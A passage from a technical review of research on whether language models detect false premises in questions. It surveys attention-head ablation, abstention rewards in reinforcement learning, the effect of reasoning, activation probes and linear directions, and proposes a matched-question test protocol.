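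However, the 1.4% applies only to questions like those mixed in. The same model still called about 12% of FalseQA's own sound questions tricky, judging by its published precision and recall, so it may partly have learned to recognise school science questions. The same problem could explain why Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model challenged every sound cancer question, since all the cancer questions in its training had false premises.

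A model can also label a question correctly but explain the label badly. MACAW correctly labeled a question about a spider's shell as tricky, but its explanation, that the shell "is not helpful to its breath", still implies that spiders have shells. It also wrongly challenged "Which planet is fourth from the Sun in our solar system?", with the explanation that the fourth planet is the Moon.

### Switching off attention heads

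In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that lead it to accept a false premise. They studied attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another. Their method, FAITH, switches off a few of these heads.

One of their examples assumes that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1920. Llama 2 gives the correct year, 1921, when asked directly, but accepts 1920 when the question presupposes it. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers ran the question once as written and once with the false year replaced by "XX". They then reran the original question, replacing one head's output with its output from the "XX" run and holding the other heads fixed. If this made the correct year more likely, that head had contributed to the error.

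They repeated this for every head and many questions and selected the heads that most often had a large effect. They then set the output of these heads to zero at the position of the false detail when the model answered new questions.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, switching off five attention heads raised accuracy on questions about films from 46.5% to 77.7%, while switching off randomly chosen heads left it at 46.2%. On questions about prizes, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 38.6%. Switching off heads found using the prize questions helped almost as much on the film questions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, heads transferred less reliably between subjects.

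FAITH's main practical problem is that someone has to identify the false words for it. For (a), a developer would have to mark "UN Security Council" as the false detail, and a developer who can do that has already found the false premise. Yuan and colleagues also didn't test questions with true premises, so their results don't show what happens when the method suppresses a true detail. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the true fact, whether or not it mentioned the mistake.

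### Rewarding justified abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common scheme gives one point for a correct final answer and zero otherwise, so, like most tests, it favours guessing over admitting ignorance. If every training problem has an answer, the model is never rewarded for questioning a problem's premises.

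*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured how reinforcement finetuning on about 40,000 maths problems affected Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The model refused to answer 30% of a set of unsolvable word problems before the training and only 8% afterwards.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions. In one, someone erases one of several consecutive integers on a blackboard, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original says the integers start at 1, but the altered version doesn't, so it has no unique answer. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. When its training included unsolvable problems, the same model replied "I don't know", which now earned a point.

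| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Ordinary training | 10% unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable word problems refused | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions refused | 9% | 99% |
| School maths problems solved | 90% | 85% |
| Competition problems solved (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

The result for factual questions is striking because the model had trained only on maths. But Shi and colleagues didn't test it on answerable factual questions, so it may have refused many of those too. Some labels were also wrong. When two of the researchers checked altered problems, they found that only 87% were properly unsolvable, so the training probably rewarded some refusals of solvable problems.

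The right share of unsolvable problems in the training data varied between models. A small maths model needed 30% rather than 10% to refuse them reliably. At 50%, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

#### Better rewards

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for abstaining also matters, because adjusting it directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search the web, sets the reward separately for each question. The researchers estimate the model's chance of answering correctly, adjust that estimate, and set the basic reward for refusing at one minus the result. If the adjusted chance is 80%, the reward for refusing is 0.2 and the model does better by answering, while at 10%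 the reward is 0.9 and it does better by refusing.

Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" still doesn't teach it to explain what is wrong with (a). *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore rewards a small model for abstaining and for correctly identifying the missing information. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) penalises unsupported assumptions and gives the highest reward for asking about a missing premise, then for an answer that depends on stated conditions, then for abstaining. Training on questions with false premises could similarly reward a correct challenge more than "I don't know", and penalise challenges to sound questions.

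Learning to abstain may not teach a model to notice false premises. *TIAR* (2026), another reinforcement-learning study, reports four sets of results in which models abstained on 66.1% to 75.7% of stale questions but only 45.6% to 47.0% of false-premise ones. The training differences that changed the first rate hardly changed the second.

Training models directly on false premises has produced modest gains. For *Judge Before Answer*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions about images, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, the required format and sound reasoning, as judged by another model. The trained model's overall score rose from 75.9 to 79.5. They didn't report the score between the two stages, so it's unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed.

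### Does longer reasoning help?

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain, even though reasoning before it replies gives it time to check the premises. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with AbstentionBench, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models were DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. They abstained less even in maths and science, the subjects their training had focused on.

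Both models learned by imitating written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence, because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved as the model learned from example replies and then from people's preferences, except on questions with missing context. It fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The improvement during preference training is also some evidence that rewards for agreeable replies aren't the main reason models accept false premises, at least for Tülu.

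Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, it solved more maths problems, but it got no better at abstaining on one set of problems with missing information and got worse on another. Its written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from its final answer.

#### Reconciling the results

In other studies, reasoning helped models put presidents in chronological order and raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points on questions that presupposed false claims. These results are compatible with AbstentionBench's because the comparisons differ. Sathyanathan and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the same model, while the 24% figure compares models with different training. Training could make a model less likely to abstain even if the trained model does better with reasoning than without it.

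The tasks also differ in whether the model can recall what it needs. Further reasoning may help it recall the true fact when a question contains a false one, but it can't recall a number missing from a maths problem, and further reasoning gives it more opportunity to invent an assumption. This may also explain why OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but not across the whole benchmark.

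Reasoning can also make a model too sceptical. In Wang and colleagues' test of the checking step, reasoning lowered the share of true Syn-QA² premises that Gemini 3 Flash accepted from 67.7% to 53.0% when the model had four relevant passages. When it had none, the share fell only from 74.0% to 71.7%. The model may have used the extra reasoning to find gaps in the evidence.

A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model pursue whatever task it has taken on. A model trying to produce an answer works around problems with the question, while a model looking for errors finds more of them, including some that aren't there. For (a), reasoning makes it easier to work out that 1931 came before 1946, but only if the model checks when the Security Council began. Training on problems that always have an answer does little to encourage that check.

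### What differences between developers suggest

Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected far more of BullshitBench's nonsense questions than GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek V3.2. Neither model size nor reasoning reliably explained such gaps, so training is a likely cause. The experiments above make this plausible, since Hu and colleagues greatly changed a model's behaviour with 256 pairs of questions, and Shi and colleagues did so by altering a tenth of the training problems. A developer could therefore make a model much better than its competitors at rejecting nonsense questions without making it much more knowledgeable.

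But we can't tell from the scores how Anthropic trained its models. It might have trained them on questions with false premises, rewarded them for disagreeing with users, or taught them a general habit of honesty that also applies to nonsensical questions. It might also have trained them to write short, direct replies, which this benchmark's judges tend to rate higher. These methods would have different side effects. For instance, a model that had learned to disagree might challenge sound questions more often, and BullshitBench doesn't include any sound questions.

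In 2023, Hu and colleagues found that ChatGPT already handled their false-premise questions well. They suspected that its training included similar questions from users, but they could not check because OpenAI had not published the data. Researchers could study the effect of such questions in a model with public training data, such as Tülu. They could repeat one stage of training with and without false-premise questions, then test both versions on nonsense questions and on sound questions that use the same technical vocabulary.

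## Testing whether the model detects the premise or the wording

Suppose a developer trains a model on anachronisms, and the model then correctly challenges (a) and (d). It may have learned to compare the dates, or it may have learned that questions with an official title and an early year usually contain a mistake. Either would lead it to challenge (a) and (d), so the developer can only find out which it learned by testing it on other questions.

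The early year is a *surface cue*, a feature of wording, topic or format that is correlated with false premises in a set of questions but doesn't make them false. "Who was Emperor of Brazil in 1845?" also has an early year, but its premise is true. The two explanations, that the model detects the false premise or that it reacts to the cue, predict different results when the questions change.

| Change from the training questions | If the model checks premises | If it reacts to surface cues |
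|---|---|---|
| New topic, such as medicine instead of government | It still challenges false premises and answers sound questions. | It misses false premises that lack the cues, and challenges sound questions that have them. |
| New trigger, such as "stop" instead of "who" | Its replies hardly change. | It challenges less often, whether or not the premise is false. |
| New kind of error, such as the category error in (c) | It catches many of the new errors. | It answers as if nothing were wrong. |

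A model that fails on a new kind of error doesn't necessarily rely on cues in the wording, because it could have separate checks for dates and categories that don't use those cues.

Models can learn to react to cues. The fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B challenged every sound question about cancer, probably because the topic had become a cue. Older models also reacted to cues. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) asked models to judge whether one sentence followed from another, then put the first sentence inside a construction that presupposed it. This shouldn't have changed the answer, but OpenAI's models of the time answered "follows" more often, whether or not that was correct.

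### How much the wording gives away

Before testing a model, a developer should find out how well a program can do on the test from the wording alone. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) did this for the answers in TruthfulQA, a test that pairs each of 790 questions, mostly about common misconceptions, with a true answer and a false one. A simple classifier was given six features of each answer, including its length and its number of negative words, but not the question. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Negative words helped most, probably because the true answer to a question about a misconception often denies something.

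Another test, HaluEval QA, was much worse. Its made-up answers averaged 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its accurate ones. The same six features reached 0.973 on this test.

Namjoo and colleagues repaired TruthfulQA by repeatedly removing the pair that most strengthened these six cues. On the remaining 476 pairs, the cues predicted the answer with an AUROC of 0.528, close to guessing. A developer could audit false-premise questions in the same way, but passing would rule out only those six cues, and particular words or topics could still reveal the answer.

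A *bag-of-words* classifier covers more cues. It records which words a question contains, ignores their order, and learns a weight for each. It can't compare dates or look anything up, so it can only identify false-premise questions from their vocabulary.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* shows why a bag-of-words baseline matters. Wagner trained probes on the activations of five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, recorded just before they answered. The questions came from SelfAware, which mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. The probes separated the two groups with scores of 0.97 to 0.99, but a bag-of-words classifier reached 0.87. The two groups come from different sources and use different vocabulary, so most of the separation was possible without a language model. The probes' high scores therefore don't by themselves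 show that the models detect unanswerable questions.

### What remains when the questions are more alike

Wagner repeated the test on 500 questions with sound premises and 500 with false premises from CREPE. All of them come from the same Reddit forum, so they differ less in style. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
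| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | Not reported | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probe trained on the same collection | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.97–0.99 | 0.65–0.70 |

The confidence measure uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. On CREPE, it barely distinguished false-premise questions from sound ones, because the models gave their answers to both kinds about the same probability. Asking about the premise directly helped only a little. On average, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the premise a 93% probability of being sound for sound questions and 84% for false-premise ones.

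The probes did better than either of these and the bag-of-words classifier. But activations also carry information about tone, grammar and topic that a list of words leaves out, which could explain part of the gap between 0.59 and about 0.7.

The transfer result is stronger evidence of a general signal. A probe trained on SelfAware can't have learned wordings peculiar to CREPE's false-premise questions, because it wasn't trained on those questions. It still reached 0.65 to 0.70, and each transferred probe's improvement over guessing was between 74% and 95% of the CREPE-trained probe's improvement on the same model.

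The faulty questions in both collections could still share a cue, such as sounding more speculative. Training the bag-of-words classifier on SelfAware and testing it on CREPE would be a simple check, but Wagner reports only its scores within each collection. Wagner also reports no result for a probe trained on CREPE and tested on SelfAware.

In another control, Wagner tested whether the probes were only detecting questions that the model would get wrong. After retraining on SelfAware without the answerable questions that the models had got wrong, the probes still separated those questions from the unanswerable ones at 0.97 to 0.98, so they weren't just measuring difficulty. Vocabulary may have helped here too, since the hard answerable questions come from the same sources as the easy ones.

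Wagner also tried questions that differed only in the name of a country, either well known or invented, so the two groups otherwise shared the same vocabulary. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested, the SelfAware probe reached 0.76 on these questions, and a probe trained on them reached 0.64 on SelfAware. Familiarity with the names may explain some of this, as with the known-entity features. The model's ordinary confidence identified the invented countries even better, at 0.90, so a probe wasn't needed.

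### Using the probe to decide when to challenge

Wagner's instruction to point out false assumptions made models challenge many sound questions too. The proposed fix adds the instruction only when the probe's score suggests a false premise. Wagner set the threshold so that 35% of questions received the instruction, and tested the fix on 120 questions of each type that the probe hadn't seen in training. As a control, Wagner also gave the instruction to a random 35% of questions.

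The last column applies the earlier base-rate formula, with 13% of questions having a false premise.

| Model | When it gets the instruction | False premises contested | Sound questions contested | Share of challenges justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Always | 74% | 57% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | At random | 26% | 20% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | When the probe suggests it | 42% | 14% | 31% |
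| Qwen 2.5 7B | Always | 76% | 78% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | At random | 27% | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | When the probe suggests it | 41% | 16% | 28% |

The random gate reduced the number of challenges without making them more accurate, so the improvement came from the probe's choice of questions. In 1,000 questions, Llama would make about 55 justified challenges and 122 false ones with the probe, compared with 96 and 496 if it always had the instruction. At this base rate, the probe would about double the precision of challenges, whereas Wagner says it roughly triples it. More than two-thirds of the challenges would still be false.

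Many of the justified challenges were also badly explained. When Llama always had the instruction, an automatic comparison with CREPE's corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises. The comparison may have missed some correct challenges that were worded differently.

Without the instruction, Llama challenged none of the false premises, but this probably exaggerates the problem. The prompt asked for an answer in a few words, and responses were cut off after 24 tokens, which left little room for a correction. The program that counted challenges also looked for set phrases, so it could have missed challenges worded differently.

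A probe with an AUROC of about 0.7 would be even less useful for blocking questions outright. Wagner looked for thresholds that would let models answer no more than 15% of false-premise questions. On new questions, the models answered 7% to 9% of those with false premises, but only 9% to 27% of the sound ones.

The repair shows that the activations contain information about false premises that the model doesn't use when it follows the instruction. It is weaker evidence that this information is general, because the probe was trained on other questions from CREPE. Repeating the test with the SelfAware probe would show whether a signal learned from another dataset is good enough to determine when the model should challenge a premise.

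### One signal or several

A general check might appear in a model as a single *direction*, a pattern of change in its activations that distinguishes faulty questions from sound ones whatever the fault. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for one using questions that a model had to answer from a passage. Some passages contained the answer and others didn't. The direction is a difference between two averages:

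v = (average activation on unanswerable questions) − (average activation on answerable questions)

A new question with activations h gets the score h · v / |v|, which measures how far h extends along the direction v. The researchers calculated a direction at several token positions in each layer, then chose the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when they added it to the activations.

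Tests on four collections of passage questions and two models compared this direction-based method with an ordinary trained classifier. Within a collection, the classifier found slightly more of the unanswerable questions. On collections it hadn't trained on, its detection rate fell by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the direction-based method. The classifier had probably learned more of the incidental differences in its training questions.

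Lavi and colleagues then tested the same directions on SelfAware and CREPE. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of faulty questions a detector finds with the share of flagged questions that are actually faulty. They aren't comparable with AUROC scores.

| Test collection | Original threshold | Threshold reset for the new collection |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 46.0–56.7 | 71.3–78.7 |
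| CREPE | 35.6–46.0 | 59.1–61.9 |

The directions carried over well to SelfAware and less well to CREPE, but even these results required resetting the threshold with labelled questions from the new collection. Detecting a missing answer is also a different task from detecting a false premise. A model can detect that a passage lacks an answer from the passage alone, but it needs knowledge learned in training to detect that the Security Council didn't exist in 1931.

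Adding a direction strongly enough made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction therefore controls how readily the models abstain, and increasing its strength doesn't help them distinguish the two groups.

#### From impossible calculations to false premises

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, came closer to testing transfer from category errors. They used maths and programming problems that break a formal rule. One is to find the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Another is to check in code whether the number 1 starts with the character "1", a category error that fails because the operation applies only to text.

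In 11 models, a single direction separated impossible problems from possible ones at an average AUROC of 0.94. Difficulty didn't explain this, because the same method separated hard problems from easy ones at only 0.61. Length didn't explain it either, because the direction still reached 0.80 on school maths problems matched for length.

When Du and Hu tested such directions on FalseQA's false-premise questions, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, so how well a signal learned from formal problems carried over to ordinary false premises varied from hardly at all to well. FalseQA is also an easy test with imperfectly matched questions, so some of the success may come from wording. In their main tests, Du and Hu treated a detector that ranked everything backwards as being as good as one that ranked everything correctly. If they did the same here, a low score could come from a signal that pointed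 the wrong way.

#### Different reasons for abstaining

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) asked in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* whether one direction could serve different reasons for abstaining. They compared ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests, mainly in Qwen 3 4B. They paired each faulty question with a sound one built from the same template, such as "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", about an invented book, and the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*.

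The overlap between directions was measured with the cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Reasons compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous question and fictional thing | 0.16 |
| Fictional thing and harmful request | 0.19 |
| Ambiguous question and harmful request | 0.09 |

Random directions in this model had cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real but small, though it still affected behaviour. The model originally gave an uncertain answer when asked who played a character called Susie Trenton in a film. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an invented actress. The effects were uneven, since subtracting the direction for ambiguity made the model abstain less on questions about fictional things but had little effect on its responses to harmful requests.

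Itai and colleagues also calculated directions from faulty and sound questions taken from separate datasets, as earlier researchers had done. These directions changed the model's behaviour less than those from matched pairs did. The unmatched sets probably mixed differences in topic and style into the direction, which is a good reason to match the wording before looking for a general signal.

Results are similar for questions about images. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found features that were more active when a model correctly chose "Unanswerable", then strengthened them. This helped most when a question didn't fit the image or the answer options, and less when the correct option was missing. In a language model, strengthening features found with unsolvable maths problems helped on other maths problems but was less effective on questions that required combining several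 documents.

So one direction doesn't work equally well for every reason for abstaining. What these reasons share may also have more to do with deciding to abstain than with detecting a fault. If so, two models could have the same general tendency to respond "I can't answer that", but only one could detect a false premise.

### Training on one problem and testing on others

Changes in a model's replies are better evidence of what users would experience than probes are. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained models on a single faulty problem, which was to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem leaves out the initial rate.

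The method uses no labelled answers. The model writes 32 replies to the problem without special instruction. A frozen copy of the model, told to abstain if the problem is unanswerable, calculates the probability of each possible next token in those replies. Training then moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. Li and Gu repeated this ten times, then tested the model without the instruction on 744 questions in maths, history and science.

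| Qwen 3 4B | Unanswerable questions it abstained on | Answerable questions it got right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Trained on the faulty payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Trained on the same problem with the rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% |

The restored version differed by one sentence and produced no gain, which rules out the payphone topic and most of the wording as the cause. Five short problems with missing information and no maths also raised abstention, to 76.7% on average. The trained model wrongly abstained on only 3.2% of answerable questions, so it hadn't just become more likely to abstain on every question.

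The training seems to have changed how the model used a signal it already had. A probe fitted to the original model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable problems with a score of 0.957 before training and 0.955 afterwards. Before training, the model often noted in its written reasoning that the problem had a gap, but it answered anyway in 42.7% of those cases. After training, it did so in 4.5%.

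This is good evidence that learning to act on one kind of fault can transfer to other subjects. But Li and Gu studied missing information, and they used small models from one family. *TIAR*'s training changed abstention on stale questions but hardly changed it on false-premise questions, so we can't assume that training will transfer to false premises. Shi and colleagues' maths training did carry over to unanswerable factual questions, but the model may only have learned a general habit of refusing. None of these studies trained a model on one kind of false premise and measured its replies to another.

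### A protocol for telling the two apart

A developer can run the missing test with a few hundred questions about dates and categories, matched to keep the wording from revealing whether the premise is faulty. The developer then tests the model on questions unlike those it trained on.

**1. Match the wording.** The questions about Brazil's emperors and presidents in 1845 and 1905 already form a suitable block of four. Category errors can use the same arrangement:

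| | Ethanol | The Treaty of Versailles |
|---|---|---|
| What is the boiling point of …? | Sound | Category error |
| Who signed …? | Category error | Sound |

A bag-of-words classifier scores a question by adding up the weights of its words. Let b and s be the weights for the two question wordings, and e and t the weights for ethanol and the treaty. The sound questions score b + e and s + t, and the faulty ones score b + t and s + e. Both pairs add up to b + s + e + t, so the classifier can't score both sound questions above both faulty ones, and within each block it can do no better than guess.

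All four questions must go into the same set, either training or test. If three of them were in the training set, their weights would bias the classifier toward the wrong answer on the fourth.

**2. Baselines.** The developer should still run a bag-of-words classifier on the finished set, since a mistake in matching would raise its score above 0.5. A second baseline should measure how often each question's main phrases occur together in a large collection of text. "Treaty" and "boiling point" rarely do, so a model could challenge (c) only because the combination is unusual. The set should therefore include some faulty questions that use related words, such as the one about the treaty's rank in the German army, and some sound questions that use unlikely combinations.

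The developer should check separately whether the model knows the relevant facts, using direct questions such as "Did Brazil have an emperor in 1905?" If the model gets one wrong, the developer should leave the corresponding block out of the main comparison, because ignorance would look like a failure to transfer.

**4. Held-out triggers and domains.** If the training questions all begin "Who was", the test could include "Which ministers did the Emperor of Brazil appoint in 1905?", where "the" implies that Brazil had an emperor that year, along with the same question about 1845, when it did. A separate test should keep the triggers and change the domain, such as from political offices to sport.

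Two datasets of presuppositions offer more triggers. *PROPRES* (2023) covers six types, including "again" and comparatives, in five sentence environments. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) isolates eight types and includes useful controls. "Did Ann stop smoking?" implies that she used to smoke but not that she stopped. A model that treated everything in the question as a premise would correctly infer that she used to smoke but wrongly infer that she stopped. Simple triggers are the best starting point because Parrish and colleagues found that models trained on such inferences handled simple cases but missed how people's judgements vary with context.

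**5. Holding out kinds of error.** One copy of the model should be trained on anachronisms and tested on category errors, and another should be trained and tested the other way around. Both training sets also need to include sound questions. Two more copies should be trained for comparison. One should be trained on the same kind of error it is tested on, to show how much improvement is possible. The other should be trained only on sound questions, such as Li and Gu's restored payphone problem.

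The same design extends to other faults. Kirichenko and colleagues sort reasons for abstaining into six groups, and Li and colleagues, in *Judge Before Answer*, divide false premises about images into thirteen subtypes by the ability needed to spot them. A developer could leave out one group or subtype at a time.

Tests should measure both the model's activations and its replies. Training a probe on anachronisms and testing it on category errors, or the reverse, shows whether the signal it detects transfers between them. Scoring the replies in pairs, like those about Brazil, shows whether the model uses that signal when it answers.

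| Result on the held-out questions | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Correct pairs increase for new triggers, new domains and new kinds of error. | A general check of premises |
| They increase for new triggers and domains, but not for new kinds of error. | Separate checks for dates and categories |
| They increase only when the trigger or domain is familiar. | Learned surface cues |
| Challenges to false and sound questions rise by the same amount. | A greater readiness to object |
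| The probe transfers but the replies don't improve. | A signal that the model doesn't act on |

The result may depend on which type of error the model is trained on. A model trained on category errors could learn to notice unlikely combinations of words, which would help little with "Emperor of Brazil in 1905". If training on anachronisms improved detection of category errors but not vice versa, this shortcut would be a likely reason, and the word-association baseline would help to confirm it.

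Judging by the probes, partial transfer is more likely than full transfer or none. Suppose training on anachronisms raises the share of correct pairs on category errors from 40% to 60%, while training directly on category errors raises it to 80%. Training on anachronisms then produces half the gain of direct training. A developer could reasonably conclude that the model has learned something general about premises, but should still include category errors in its training.
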